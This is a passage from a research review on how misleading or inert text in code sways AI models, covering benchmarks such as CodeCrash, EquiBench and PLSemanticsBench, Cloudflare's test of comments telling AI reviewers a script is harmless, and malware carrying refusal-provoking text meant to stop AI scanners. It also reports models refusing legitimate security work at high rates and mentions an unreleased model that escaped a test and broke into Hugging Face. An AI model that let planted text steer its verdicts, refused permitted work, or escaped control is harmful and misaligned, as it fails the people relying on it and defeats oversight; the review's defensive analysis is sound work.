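Mahmud and colleagues also read 20 runs closely. In one, the planted strings disrupted Opus's search for a word from the issue. In another, an agent wrongly blamed an edit for a failing test and submitted an incorrect fix. Some agents noticed that the code looked strange and used the project's version history to undo the edits. This would make the measured drops smaller, so the researchers limited the number of planted words.

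Each version combined three edits, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from inert text. The researchers describe a generator that would make only routine refactorings, but they have not run it.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured renaming separately. They replaced a repository's own names consistently with plausible alternatives, so that `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, and translated the issue description to match. This lowered the success rates of three models on SWE-bench Verified by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Reordering the definitions within files, or rewriting the code around the bug, lowered them by only 0.8 to 3.4 points. Names therefore mattered more than structure in these tests, though the researchers restructured only the files or passages that the correct fix would change.

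When all the edits were combined, including a reworded issue description, more than 80% of the agents' extra actions were for navigating the repository. In one case, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

The models' memory of the tasks probably explains some of the loss. When Chen and colleagues gave models only a task's label and parts of its description, the models recalled specific details of the repository or its fix for more than 65% of tasks. The edits lowered GPT-5.4-mini's solve rate from 46.8% to 35.6% on the older tasks, but on 110 tasks newer than the model, it solved 17.3% both before and after the edits. The researchers conclude that the edits remove familiar clues without making the tasks harder. However, the same proportional loss on the new tasks would be only about 4 points, and 110 tasks are too few to detect a difference that small reliably.

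### Security puzzles with code that agents can run

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the player has to recover a secret text, called the flag, from a program or system. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) made 23 edited versions of each of 16 Python challenges. They gave 13 configurations of nine models a command line, a way to run Python, and five attempts at every version.

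| Version of the challenge | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| Names replaced | 97.3% |
| Comments added | 97.0% |
| Redundant conditions added | 95.1% |
| Unused functions added | 94.3% |
| Dead loops added | 88.5% |
| All four additions | 64.0% |
| Names replaced and all four additions | 55.7% |

The agents handled new names and added comments almost perfectly. The names were random, and the comments were unrelated programming phrases or meaningless strings, so the experiment tests how agents handle missing clues and clutter more than how they handle false claims about the code. The researchers also chose challenges that strong models could solve reliably, so a small weakness might not show up.

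Combining the four additions did far more harm than any one of them alone. Each addition was smaller in the combined version, so the total length was similar and doesn't by itself explain the difference. The agents made about twice as many tool calls as on the original challenges, and many of these were searches for the few lines that mattered.

Across the whole experiment, 97.9% of failures came from reaching the limit of 200,000 tokens and 1.1% from submitting wrong flags. Zhu and colleagues' agents, which could not test their answers, mostly failed by submitting wrong ones. For agents that can run code, inert text may do more to use up tokens than to create false beliefs, but they still fail if it uses up too many.

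In three of the challenges, running the supplied program was enough to reveal the flag. The agents solved nearly every version of these, including heavily obfuscated ones, often without trying to understand the code.

### Why the effects differ in size

Three of the studies measured renaming on its own, and its effect ranged from less than 1 point to 33.

| Study | Task | Information about the problem | Could run the code | Success before and after renaming |
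|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honarvar and colleagues, all models | Recover a secret text | Instructions for the challenge | Yes | 98.0% → 97.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.1 | Repair a bug | Issue description | Yes | 44.6% → 37.2% |
| Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex | Find an unknown flaw | None | No | 63.3% → 30.0% |

A repair agent can learn what is going wrong from the issue description, which often also contains words to search for. The agent can then run tests to see whether its fix works. An agent looking for an unknown flaw has to decide for itself which parts of a large project to examine, and names are one of the few quick guides. If the names are misleading, the agent may never reach the relevant code.

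The studies differ in other ways too, including the programming language, the amount of code and whether the new names were random or misleading. The agent in *AgentXploit* also had to find flaws without a description, but similar edits had no clear effect on its success rate, so a missing description doesn't always lead to a large loss.

No experiment has yet varied these conditions one at a time. CyberGym could be used to do this, because an agent can be given the same edited program with or without a description of the flaw, and with or without permission to run it. Zhu and colleagues tested only the case with no description and no permission to run the program.

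## Tests of reasoning about execution and equivalence

To judge code by its behaviour, a model has to work out what the code does. To call `find` vulnerable for the right reason, the model has to trace the function on one harmful input and see which query it produces. Calling a function safe is harder, because the model has to rule out harm on every input an attacker could send.

Researchers test how well models reason about execution and equivalence by asking them to predict what a program does on a given input and to judge whether two programs are equivalent. In the tests below, the models reasoned from the code's text without running it.

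### Predicting what a function returns

*CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 17 models could predict what short Python functions would return for a given input. Of the 1,279 questions, 800 came from CRUXEval, which uses small functions written by a language model, and 479 came from LiveCodeBench, which uses solutions that people submitted to a programming site. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and several sizes of Llama and Qwen.

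The researchers edited the functions in ways that left their return values unchanged. Some edits added comments that misdescribed the code, print statements with similarly false messages, or hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Others replaced names with neutral ones, rewrote conditions in a roundabout way, or added code that had no effect, such as branches that never run. The print statements produced extra output, but the questions were only about the return value.

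Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) break the results down by type of edit in *CODECRASH*, an earlier version of the paper. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the 17 models had to answer immediately.

| Edit | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral names | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| Roundabout conditions | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Inert code added | 8.0 | 3.9 |
| All three of these edits | 13.2 | 15.5 |
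| False comments | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| False printed messages | 12.3 | 15.0 |
| Wrong hints | 7.1 | 17.8 |

Neutral names did little harm on CRUXEval, where every function is already called `f`, and more on LiveCodeBench, where the original function names describe the task. False comments did more harm than neutral names on both benchmarks.

The paper's best-known figure, an average loss of 23.2%, is a share of each model's original score, so a fall from 60% to 46% would count as a loss of about 23%. The figure also includes the effects of changes other than misleading text. The earlier version reports the same average and gives half of the weight to the code that combines neutral names, roundabout conditions and inert code.

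When the models worked through the code step by step before answering, the average loss shrank to 13.8%. Their accuracy on unedited code also rose sharply. The table gives results for two models on the LiveCodeBench questions, including a test in which the prompt told them to ignore comments.

| Model and way of answering | Original code | False comments | False comments, told to ignore them |
|---|---|---|---|
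| GPT-4o, at once | 65% | 46% | 46% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 94% | 87% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V3, at once | 68% | 40% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3, step by step | 92% | 70% | 82% |

The instruction to ignore comments had almost no effect on immediate answers, but it recovered about half of DeepSeek-V3's loss when the model reasoned step by step. A model that has to answer immediately has little room to trace the code, so it may have nothing else to base its answer on when told to ignore the comments.

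Step-by-step reasoning helped most against wrong hints, cutting the average loss from 20% to 6%, and least against printed messages, where the loss fell only from 24% to 20%. A print statement is part of the execution, so models included its message when they traced the code, and some then treated it as true.

Lam and colleagues also tested three models trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B lost at most about 2 points to wrong hints. OpenAI's o3-mini lost far more, and on LiveCodeBench it lost more at its high reasoning setting (28 points) than at its low one (20 points). In one of QwQ's few failures, the model derived the correct output early, but the hint contradicted it, and the model rechecked its work repeatedly until it produced only "Hmm". So longer reasoning usually protects a model from misleading text, but it also gives the model more chances to abandon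 a correct answer.

The result was different when the task was reversed, so that models saw a function and its output and had to supply an input that would produce it. False comments did not lower the average score, and they raised it by about 4% when models answered immediately. Many inputs can give the same output, so a model can choose one that avoids the difficult parts of the code, and Lam and colleagues found that the false comments encouraged such shortcuts. A steady score after an edit therefore doesn't prove that the model was unaffected by the edit.

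### When + means subtraction

A model could predict outputs well without applying the language's rules, because it has seen so much similar code. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by changing the rules. Its benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, uses a small C-like language. The prompt includes the language's formal semantics, which are rules that define exactly what each step of a program does.

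Consider a program of two lines.

```c
x = 7 + 2;
y = x + 1;
```

The usual rule for `+` replaces two numbers with their sum. Suppose the prompt instead gives a rule that replaces v₁ + v₂ with v₁ − v₂. The program then runs as follows:

1. `7 + 2` becomes 5, and the program stores 5 in `x`.
2. In the second line, the program looks up `x` and gets `5 + 1`.
3. `5 + 1` becomes 4, and the program stores 4 in `y`.

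The correct final state is x = 5 and y = 4. A model that still applies the usual meaning of `+` will answer 9 and 10.

The benchmark swaps several pairs of symbols at once, including `+` with `-`, `<` with `>`, and "and" with "or". Another variant replaces the familiar symbols with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which few models will have encountered in code. The model has to learn the letters' meanings from the rules, but those meanings don't conflict with ones it learned in training.

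Thimmaiah and colleagues tested 11 models: GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, QwQ-32B, Llama 3.3 70B, two Qwen 2.5 models, and three Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The table shows how often some of them predicted the final state of programs that were typically about 19 lines long.

| Model | Familiar symbols | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
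| GPT-4o-mini, step by step | 65% | 3% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 77% | 2% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95% | 3% | 77% |
| QwQ-32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |

According to the paper's summary, changed meanings and longer programs lowered scores by up to 40 to 60 points, and some rows of the table show larger drops. Most models did much better with new symbols than with swapped meanings, even though both required using the rules in the prompt. Their main difficulty with the swapped symbols was therefore the conflict with what they had learned, rather than an inability to apply a new rule. A multiple-choice test showed that most of the models could read the notation almost perfectly.

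The size of the effect depended on how the prompt expressed the rules. QwQ-32B scored 7% on swapped meanings with the notation used for the table, but 71% with another notation that defined the same language. A model that scores near zero with one notation may therefore do much better with another.

Longer programs were harder for every model. On randomly generated programs of about 800 lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 69% right when symbols had their usual meanings and 39% when those meanings were swapped.

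In the hardest task, models had to write out the full trace of a short program, including every rule applied and every intermediate state. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 35% with swapped symbols. It scored 32% with familiar ones, so the swap doesn't explain the low score. A single error made the whole trace wrong. A typical trace had 20 steps, and a model that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, would complete only about 36% of such traces (0.95²⁰). A score of 35% is therefore compatible with getting about 95% of steps right.

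In ordinary code, `+` has its familiar meaning, or at least one that its programmers expect, so relying on habit usually gives the right answer. For a model that reviews such code, the relevant results are in the first column, where the strongest models were almost perfect on short programs. The tests with swapped symbols measure whether a model follows a given definition that conflicts with a symbol's familiar meaning.

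That conflict does arise in ordinary code, because programmers choose the names. For example, a function called `escape` might return its input unchanged, although its name suggests that it escapes the input. This is only an analogy to PLSemanticsBench, where the programs had random variable names and the researchers did not test false ones. A similar weakness appears outside programming. In *Code over Words*, Xu, Yin and colleagues had models reason under physical laws written as changeable text. They found that the models struggled to accept a rule such as "lava is safe", and that larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones.

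### Deciding whether two programs are equivalent

Predicting a program's output involves one input, while judging whether two programs are equivalent involves every possible input. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,400 pairs of programs in six categories, each with 200 equivalent and 200 inequivalent pairs. Random guessing would score 50%. The table shows the results for 17 models.

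| Category | How the programs in a pair differ | Average | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead code (C) | One has had code removed, either dead or live | 47.9% | 68.8% |
| Graphics processors (CUDA) | A compiler has reorganised the loops and memory use | 52.4% | 62.3% |
| Assembly (x86-64) | A search program has looked for a faster sequence of instructions | 65.8% | 84.5% |
| Algorithms (Python) | Two people's solutions to one problem | 67.3% | 84.2% |
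| Renaming (Python) | New variable names | 76.4% | 91.5% |
| Algorithms and renaming (Python) | Both of these | 67.0% | 83.2% |

Renaming was the easiest category, and adding it to a change of algorithm barely changed the average. The new names were uninformative rather than false, so these results fit other experiments in which neutral names had small effects on stronger models.

The dead-code category tests whether a model can recognise if code can affect what the program does, a skill that a classifier needs for version D of `find`. In one example, a branch never runs because it requires two pointers to hold the same address, and they point to separate pieces of memory. Removing the assignment inside the branch would therefore not change the program's behaviour, although making the branch run would change it.

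The average in this category was slightly below chance, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got only 38.5% right. Guessing is very unlikely to produce a score that low on 400 pairs, so some feature of the programs must have led the model to the wrong answer. The programs were also long, averaging about 540 lines, and the definition of equivalence was strict. Two programs counted as equivalent only if their variables matched at every corresponding point, so a difference that never reached the output still made them count as not equivalent.

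Models tended to judge programs that looked different as inequivalent. In the graphics category, o3-mini recognised 90.5% of the inequivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. An older model, o1-mini, recognised 99% and 2.5% respectively. The inequivalent pairs came from unrelated programs, so a model could score highly on them just by noticing that the programs looked different.

In a small test, o3-mini made the opposite mistake and judged different programs equivalent. Li and colleagues took an equivalent pair that the model had judged correctly and made two faulty versions, each missing a different one of two calls that make parallel threads wait for each other. If either call is missing, some threads can read data before it is ready or overwrite data that others still need. The model called both versions equivalent to the original, which had almost the same text. Two cases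 are not many, but they suggest that the model was responding to textual similarity both when it called programs equivalent and when it called them different.

The published version of *EquiBench* (2025) covers 19 models and also concludes that models often rely on how similar the programs look. The best scores in the two hardest categories were 63.8% and 76.2%. Earlier, *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (2025) found that models barely outperformed scores based on matching text. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, by Oza, Govil and colleagues, reaches the conclusion in its title using another benchmark, built by applying random sequences of edits to pairs of programs.

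The EquiBench scores are now mainly of historical interest, because the best of the 17 models tested, o3-mini, dates from January 2025 and later models are much stronger.

### Proofs instead of verdicts

Whether two programs are equivalent is a yes-or-no question, so a model can answer correctly by luck or by noticing a surface similarity. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, therefore asked models for machine-checkable proofs.

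The tests used 200 pairs of small programs, and a pair typically had about 40 statements in total. All the programs were in languages with unfamiliar symbols for operations such as addition. For half of the pairs, the language also reversed conditions, so that a loop repeated while its condition was false. The five models tested were GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, GLM-5.3, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B.

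The proofs use relational Hoare logic, a method for reasoning about two programs side by side. Its basic statement is a relational judgment,

C ∼ D : Φ ⇒ Φ′,

where C and D are pieces of the two programs. The precondition Φ describes how the programs' variables are related before the pieces run, and the postcondition Φ′ describes how they are related afterwards. The judgment is valid if, from every pair of starting states that satisfies Φ, either both pieces run forever or both finish in states that satisfy Φ′.

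For example, suppose the first program adds 1 to `x` and the second adds 2 to `y`. The judgment

x := x + 1 ∼ y := y + 2 : y = 2x ⇒ y = 2x

states that if y is twice x before these steps, it is still twice x after them. If x is 3 and y is 6, they become 4 and 8. To prove the judgment for all numbers, replace x and y in the postcondition with their new values, which gives y + 2 = 2(x + 1). The right side equals 2x + 2, and y = 2x by the precondition, so the two sides are equal.

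A proof of equivalence links many such judgments. The postcondition for one pair of pieces has to imply the precondition for the next pair. For a loop, the model has to find an invariant, a relation that holds every time the programs return to the top of the loop. The programs are equivalent if the chain begins with equal inputs and ends with equal outputs, and if, on every input, either both programs finish or neither does.

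### The gap in a fluent argument

One of the paper's examples shows why such detail matters. Two programs compute a row of pixels, and each must set `x` and `y` to zero before it starts a pixel. In outline, the first program does this:

```text
set x and y to 0
while pixels remain:
    compute the pixel, changing x and y
    move to the next pixel
    if pixels remain: set x and y to 0
```

The second does the resetting at a different point:

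```text
set x and y to 0
while pixels remain:
    unless this is the first pixel: set x and y to 0
    compute the pixel, changing x and y
    move to the next pixel
```

Claude Opus 5.5 correctly classified the two programs as equivalent, but its explanation falsely claimed that `x` and `y` have the same values in both programs every time execution reaches the top of the loop. In one run, `x` is 5 after the first pixel. The first program resets it to 0 before returning to the top of the loop, while the second returns with `x` still at 5 and then resets it.

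Opus also described the different reset points correctly elsewhere in the same answer, but did not correct the contradiction. GPT-6.1 Sol did not make the false claim, but it never stated how the variables are related between the two resets, which its argument depended on. A reader could easily accept either explanation because both reach the right conclusion and most of their steps are sound.

When Opus had to write a formal proof, it found an invariant with three cases. Before the first pixel, the variables are zero in both programs. Between pixels, they are guaranteed to be zero only in the first program. After the last pixel, they are equal. Opus's first attempt had left the loops as a single unproved assumption, and it filled in the details when asked to justify this. The checker would have rejected the relation Opus gave in its informal explanation.

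### How often current models can prove equivalence

The table combines the results for the two languages. In the first task, the models predicted the outputs of both programs on one input. In the second, they gave a verdict with an informal explanation.

| Model | Both outputs right | Verdict right | First proof accepted | Proof accepted with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.5% | 100% | 94% | Over 97% |
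| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.5% | 91% | 54.5% | 97.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 63.5% | 86.5% | 53% | 79.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78% | 78.5% | 40.5% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 93.5% | 97% | 40% | About 50% |

Within a single language, every model gave the right verdict on at least 66% of the pairs, while the acceptance rate for first proofs ranged from 36% to 94%. The proof results are better evidence of reasoning, because all 200 pairs were equivalent and a model that always answered "equivalent" would have a perfect verdict score.

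Qwen3.8-27B predicted outputs almost as well as Opus but had the fewest accepted proofs, so a model that can follow one run may still be unable to reason about all runs. In security review, such a model might be able to confirm a witness it already has but not establish that none exists.

Some of the failures had little to do with reasoning about programs. The checker could not parse 170 of the 436 first proofs it rejected. Opus in particular often produced malformed proofs, which helps explain why its acceptance rate rose so much once it could correct them.

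The overall acceptance rate rose from 56.4% to 79.7% with feedback. The checker told the models which steps had failed, and they could revise the proof up to twice. They also got chances to fix the format and to replace assumptions with proofs. Wang and colleagues counted the best of each model's attempts. They didn't test models with the same number of attempts but no feedback, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from knowing what was wrong.

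An accepted proof may also contain little reasoning by the model. Models could leave claims as assumptions, which an automatic solver then checked. In the first proofs that passed, such assumptions covered 16% of the program statements for Sol but 94% for Luna and Qwen. Of these proofs, 38 of Luna's 81 and 50 of Qwen's 80 derived nothing. The solver checked only a limited number of iterations of each loop, so an assumption it approved could still be false.

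Models could not reliably replace the checker. They agreed with the solver on 98.8% of individual claims from their own proofs, but nearly all of those claims were true. Of the 411 claims that the solver had refuted, the models accepted 27 (6.6%). Even true claims may not form a valid proof. Among Luna's first proofs whose assumptions were all correct, 14% had a false link between claims, usually because one piece of the argument did not establish what the next needed.

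These results show that the strongest models of late 2026 can reason carefully about all possible runs of a small program. The programs contained only whole-number arithmetic, conditions and loops, so the results don't show that the models could do the same for a large project with files, databases and libraries.

### Having an ability and using it

A model that can work out what code does may not do so when asked for a quick verdict. On the LiveCodeBench functions with false comments, GPT-4o answered 46% of the questions correctly when it had to respond at once and 87% when it first worked through the code in writing.

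In the study by Wang and colleagues, Opus misjudged 18 of the 200 equivalent pairs. With feedback, it produced accepted proofs for 195 of the 200, including at least 13 of the 18 it had misjudged. The comparison isn't quite fair, because asking for a proof of equivalence reveals the answer and the solver did part of the work. Still, the model could clearly do more than its wrong verdicts suggested.

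Sometimes a hint about where to look is enough for a model to find a fault it missed. After o3-mini missed the two removed calls in EquiBench, Li and colleagues told it that such calls were missing. It then recognised both programs as faulty and explained how the threads would interfere with each other.

Asking a model to reason before it answers doesn't ensure that its verdict follows from the reasoning. In one of Moon and colleagues' examples, a judge reasoned soundly but still gave the wrong verdict on code with a comment declaring it correct. In Guzmán Lorenzo's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong names for operations that it had described correctly.

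A low detection rate on code with misleading text could therefore mean that the model can't analyse the code, that it can but didn't, or that it did and then gave a verdict that ignored the analysis. To begin separating these, a tester could ask the model in one conversation whether version B of `find` is safe, and in another exactly which query the function sends to the database for the harmful input traced earlier. If the model writes out the right query but calls the function safe, it can follow the code but its verdict doesn't reflect that. If it gets the query wrong, it has failed to analyse the code correctly. The experiments on comments collected only verdicts.

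## Evidence from deployed scanners

Companies that screen code from strangers sometimes find text in it written for their AI reviewers. In March 2026, Cloudflare, which runs customers' scripts on its network, found a script for relaying internet traffic that contained thousands of lines of comments. The comments, written in several languages, told AI reviewers that the code was harmless. Cloudflare (2026) then measured how such comments affect language models' verdicts.

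### One hundred scripts from Cloudflare's network

The test used 100 scripts that Cloudflare's rules had blocked as malicious or abusive. They included 52 phishing scripts and 35 proxies, which relay traffic. A proxy can break a platform's rules without harming anyone, so a model that called one harmless may have read the code correctly.

Cloudflare made 23 versions of each script, with up to 1,000 reassuring comments scattered between the statements. Three frontier models and four cheaper ones, all unnamed, judged whether each version was malicious. Cloudflare reports 18,400 calls in total. Running all seven models once on every version would take only 16,100 calls, so one model may have been run twice.

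The table shows the share of scripts each model flagged.

| Model | No comments | 20 comments | 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Cheaper 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Cheaper 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Cheaper 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Cheaper 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |

Twenty comments reduced cheaper model 1's detections by a net 23, a drop too large to attribute to chance. The model had initially missed only ten scripts, so it could have gained at most ten detections and lost 33, and even that split gives p ≈ 0.0006. The other six models flagged about as many scripts as before, or more. Their results resemble Thornton's finding that deceptive comments made almost no difference on average.

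### Small comments or large files

Cloudflare concludes that reassuring comments are best at preventing detection when they make up less than 1% of a file. Across all models, the detection rate for such files was 53.3%, compared with 67.3% for files without comments. When comments made up more than a quarter of the file, the rate was about 98%.

This comparison mixes files of very different sizes. Twenty comments may fill much of a short script but are a tiny fraction of a multi-megabyte file, so the group below 1% contains a disproportionate number of large files. In Cloudflare's breakdown by size, the models missed most of the largest files even without comments.

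| File size | Scripts | No comments | 1 comment | 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Within most size ranges, the comments changed the detection rate little. The 7-point fall in the 500 KB to 1 MB range comes from only three scripts. Weighted by the number of scripts in each range, the overall detection rate is 66.8% with no comments, 65.1% with one and 66.9% with 20.

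Differences in file size could explain the whole drop to 53.3%. Without comments, the models flagged about 91% of the scripts under 3 MB and 17.6% of the larger ones. A third of the scripts are over 3 MB, which gives an average of 67%. A group with just over half its scripts above 3 MB would average 53% even if the comments had no effect. Cloudflare does not report how many large files the group contains. File size could also explain the high detection rate for files full of comments, because these must mostly be small files, which the models nearly always caught even without comments.

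With 20 comments, all the models together had only about three misses on scripts under 500 KB, so nearly all of cheaper model 1's 33 misses must have been on larger scripts. This model could read at most 376 KB of any file, so the comments seem to have changed its verdicts mainly on scripts that it could read only in part.

To reach 90% without comments, the model must have flagged at least 23 of the 33 scripts over 3 MB, which is odd because it received no more than about an eighth of each and the other models flagged roughly 10% of them. The parts it received may have contained good evidence, or the model may have tended to flag any fragment of a large file and the comments reduced that tendency. Cloudflare's figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

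Cloudflare considers the effect of script size its most important finding and argues that harmless library code distracts models from the few lines that matter. Another possible explanation is that the models' input left out the malicious part, since no script over 3 MB would have fit within even the largest model's 2.8 MB limit. The large scripts may also differ from the small ones in other ways. Adding harmless code to the same script in stages, while keeping it within a model's limit, would test Cloudflare's explanation more directly.

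### Comments that raise suspicion

With 1,000 comments, five of the seven models flagged more scripts than they did with none. Cloudflare suggests that the models treat so many safety claims as a sign of fraud. This is a reasonable way to judge intent, since honest programmers rarely write hundreds of notices to AI reviewers. But a model that flags a script because of its comments has not identified what the script does, and the attacker can remove the comments.

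Cloudflare reports no results for harmless scripts, so readers can't tell how many false alarms came with the higher detection rate. Some of the increase may come from missing answers. At 1,000 comments, frontier models 1 and 3 sometimes refused or returned garbled text. Cloudflare left malformed responses out of its comparison by comment share, and if it did the same here, the detection rate could rise without any new detections. Suppose frontier model 1 still flagged the same 67 scripts but gave no usable answer for 12 of the 33 it had missed. Its rate would be 67 out of 88, or 76%, which matches the figure in the table.

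The language of the comments also changed some verdicts, though it doesn't affect what a script does. With 1,000 comments, cheaper model 3 flagged 68% of the scripts when the comments were in English and 82% when they were in Russian, and it described the Russian comments as signs of social engineering. Frontier model 1 flagged 76% with English comments and 83% with Estonian, Chinese, Russian or Arabic ones. Cheaper model 2 flagged scripts most often when the comments were in English.

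These differences are less certain than the 23-point drop. The 14-point effect of Russian is the largest of 28 comparisons with English, so it probably overstates the true effect. Cloudflare also reports that frontier models 2 and 3 were biased against Chinese and Arabic, but its table shows differences of at most 4 points for them. If the effect of Russian is real, it could affect honest programmers who write comments in Russian. Testing that would require harmless scripts with ordinary comments.

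### Malware with text for AI analysts

Malware authors have been writing text aimed at AI analysts since at least January 2025. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) traces the practice through four malware families and 84 samples collected by Talos, Cisco's security research group. The earliest family contains a short comment that falsely describes the program as something harmless. Over the following 15 months, that comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts from at least four sources.

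Copying a comment takes almost no effort, so its spread is weak evidence that it works. Fetterman reports that the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. He also points out that the text must be readable to influence a model, so defenders can search for it.

Other planted text is meant to stop the analysis altogether. In September 2026, the security company ESET described a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had used in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. One comment in the script contained the kind of request that language models routinely refuse. ESET believes the group wanted an AI scanner to stop before it reached the code that installs the malware. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes the same approach in a case from June.

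These cases show that attackers expect AI scanners to examine their code. There is much less public evidence that the text has got malware past a scanner in a real attack, and ESET names no product that the comment defeated. The security company that found an earlier sample, from June 2025, thought it looked like a test run or an unfinished component. Check Point's *AI Evasion* describes a string in the sample's code that seemed to be written for an AI. According to TechRadar's *This new malware has developed a spooky way to tell AI-based detection*, Check Point's AI analysis system still spotted the malicious file.

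Analysts can only describe malware that somebody has caught, so their reports are less likely to include successful attempts to evade detection. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) describes a test in which security researchers got openly malicious code past both scanners protecting a marketplace for agent skills.

### When the model gives no verdict

A comment that provokes a refusal gets code past the scanner if the software around the model treats the absence of a warning as a clean result, even if the comment doesn't convince the model that the code is safe.

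Suppose a scanner receives 100 malicious files. Its model flags 60, clears 20 and refuses to analyse 20. The detection rate is 75% among files that received a verdict. If the scanner blocks only flagged files, 40 malicious files get through. If it also holds files without a verdict, 20 get through, but someone has to examine the held files.

ESET therefore advises that a lack of output should trigger further checks, and that no single model should be able to declare code safe. Garbled answers should also trigger further checks, because a program that looks for the word "malicious" can't act on them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a classifier to approve or block its actions. According to finisky's *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier*, the classifier treats an unreadable answer as a separate outcome and blocks the action when in doubt.

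Holding files back has a drawback, too. Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* (2026) notes that passing refusals to a person takes time, which may let an attacker finish the attack. Talos also tested 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on security work, and found that higher reasoning settings sometimes produced weaker or blocked responses. Raising the reasoning setting therefore does not reliably fix missing verdicts.

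Models can refuse honest security work even without planted text, because the work involves dangerous material. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cisco Talos' *The Safety Penalty* reports that Hugging Face's main cloud model refused to help investigate the breach. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with fewer restrictions that anyone can download, but switching delayed its response. Talos recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse.

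### Alarming words in harmless code

AI companies enforce their usage policies partly by training models to refuse and partly with separate classifiers that block requests or answers. Both the models and the classifiers could misclassify harmless code as an attack because of the words in it, but there is little published evidence on this.

The best figures concern requests rather than code. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 messages that students sent to language models while defending computer systems in a competition. All the requests were legitimate, yet the models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague or unhelpful answers as refusals. They refused 30.5% of messages with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest. For malware analysis, the refusal rate was 34.3%.

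The researchers describe the two groups of messages as equivalent in meaning, but they sorted real messages by keyword rather than writing matched pairs. Students who used the word "exploit" may have been asking for riskier help. The presence of alarming words or claims of authorisation predicted refusals only slightly better than chance, while a representation of the whole message predicted them well. The words therefore explain at most part of the refusals.

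The models also refused messages that mentioned authorisation more often, at a rate of 21.8% compared with 11.6%. When the researchers reworded refused messages to remove the authorisation claims, the rate fell to 13.7%. This suggests that the claims caused some of the refusals, though the models might also have accepted some of the refused messages if they were rerun unchanged. The models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, date from 2024.

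Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a classifier added in June blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This is partly deliberate, because the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that dangerous ones are less likely to get through. In a companion post, Anthropic lists debugging and malware reverse engineering among the uses it doesn't intend to block. Neither post gives a false-alarm rate for ordinary code.

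The rest of the evidence comes from user complaints. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* counts more than 30 reports of policy blocks on seemingly harmless work in April 2026. In the forum thread *We are unable to complete this request because it was blocked*, a commenter recalls a game project that had problems because of words like "explode" and "destroy". In *Critical False Positives in Safety Filters Blocking Advanced AI Architecture Research*, a user complains that Google's filter reacted to the names of files and variables.

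Users can't see why a classifier blocked them, so their explanations are guesses. Another thread, *Claude opus 4.7*, reports blocks on edits as small as changing a value from true to false, with no alarming words. A simple experiment could settle whether alarming names cause a given classifier to block code, by submitting the same harmless programs with neutral and with alarming names and comparing how often it blocks each version.

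### Classifiers that approve an agent's actions

Coding agents need permission for risky actions such as deleting files or sending data elsewhere. Some products now have another model decide whether to grant it. The agent can explain to that model why its action is safe, which again raises the question of whether persuasive text can sway the decision.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose and the output of its tools so that the classifier judges "what the agent did, not what the agent said". Restoring them lowered performance in the company's tests, though Anthropic thinks the longer transcript may be part of the reason.

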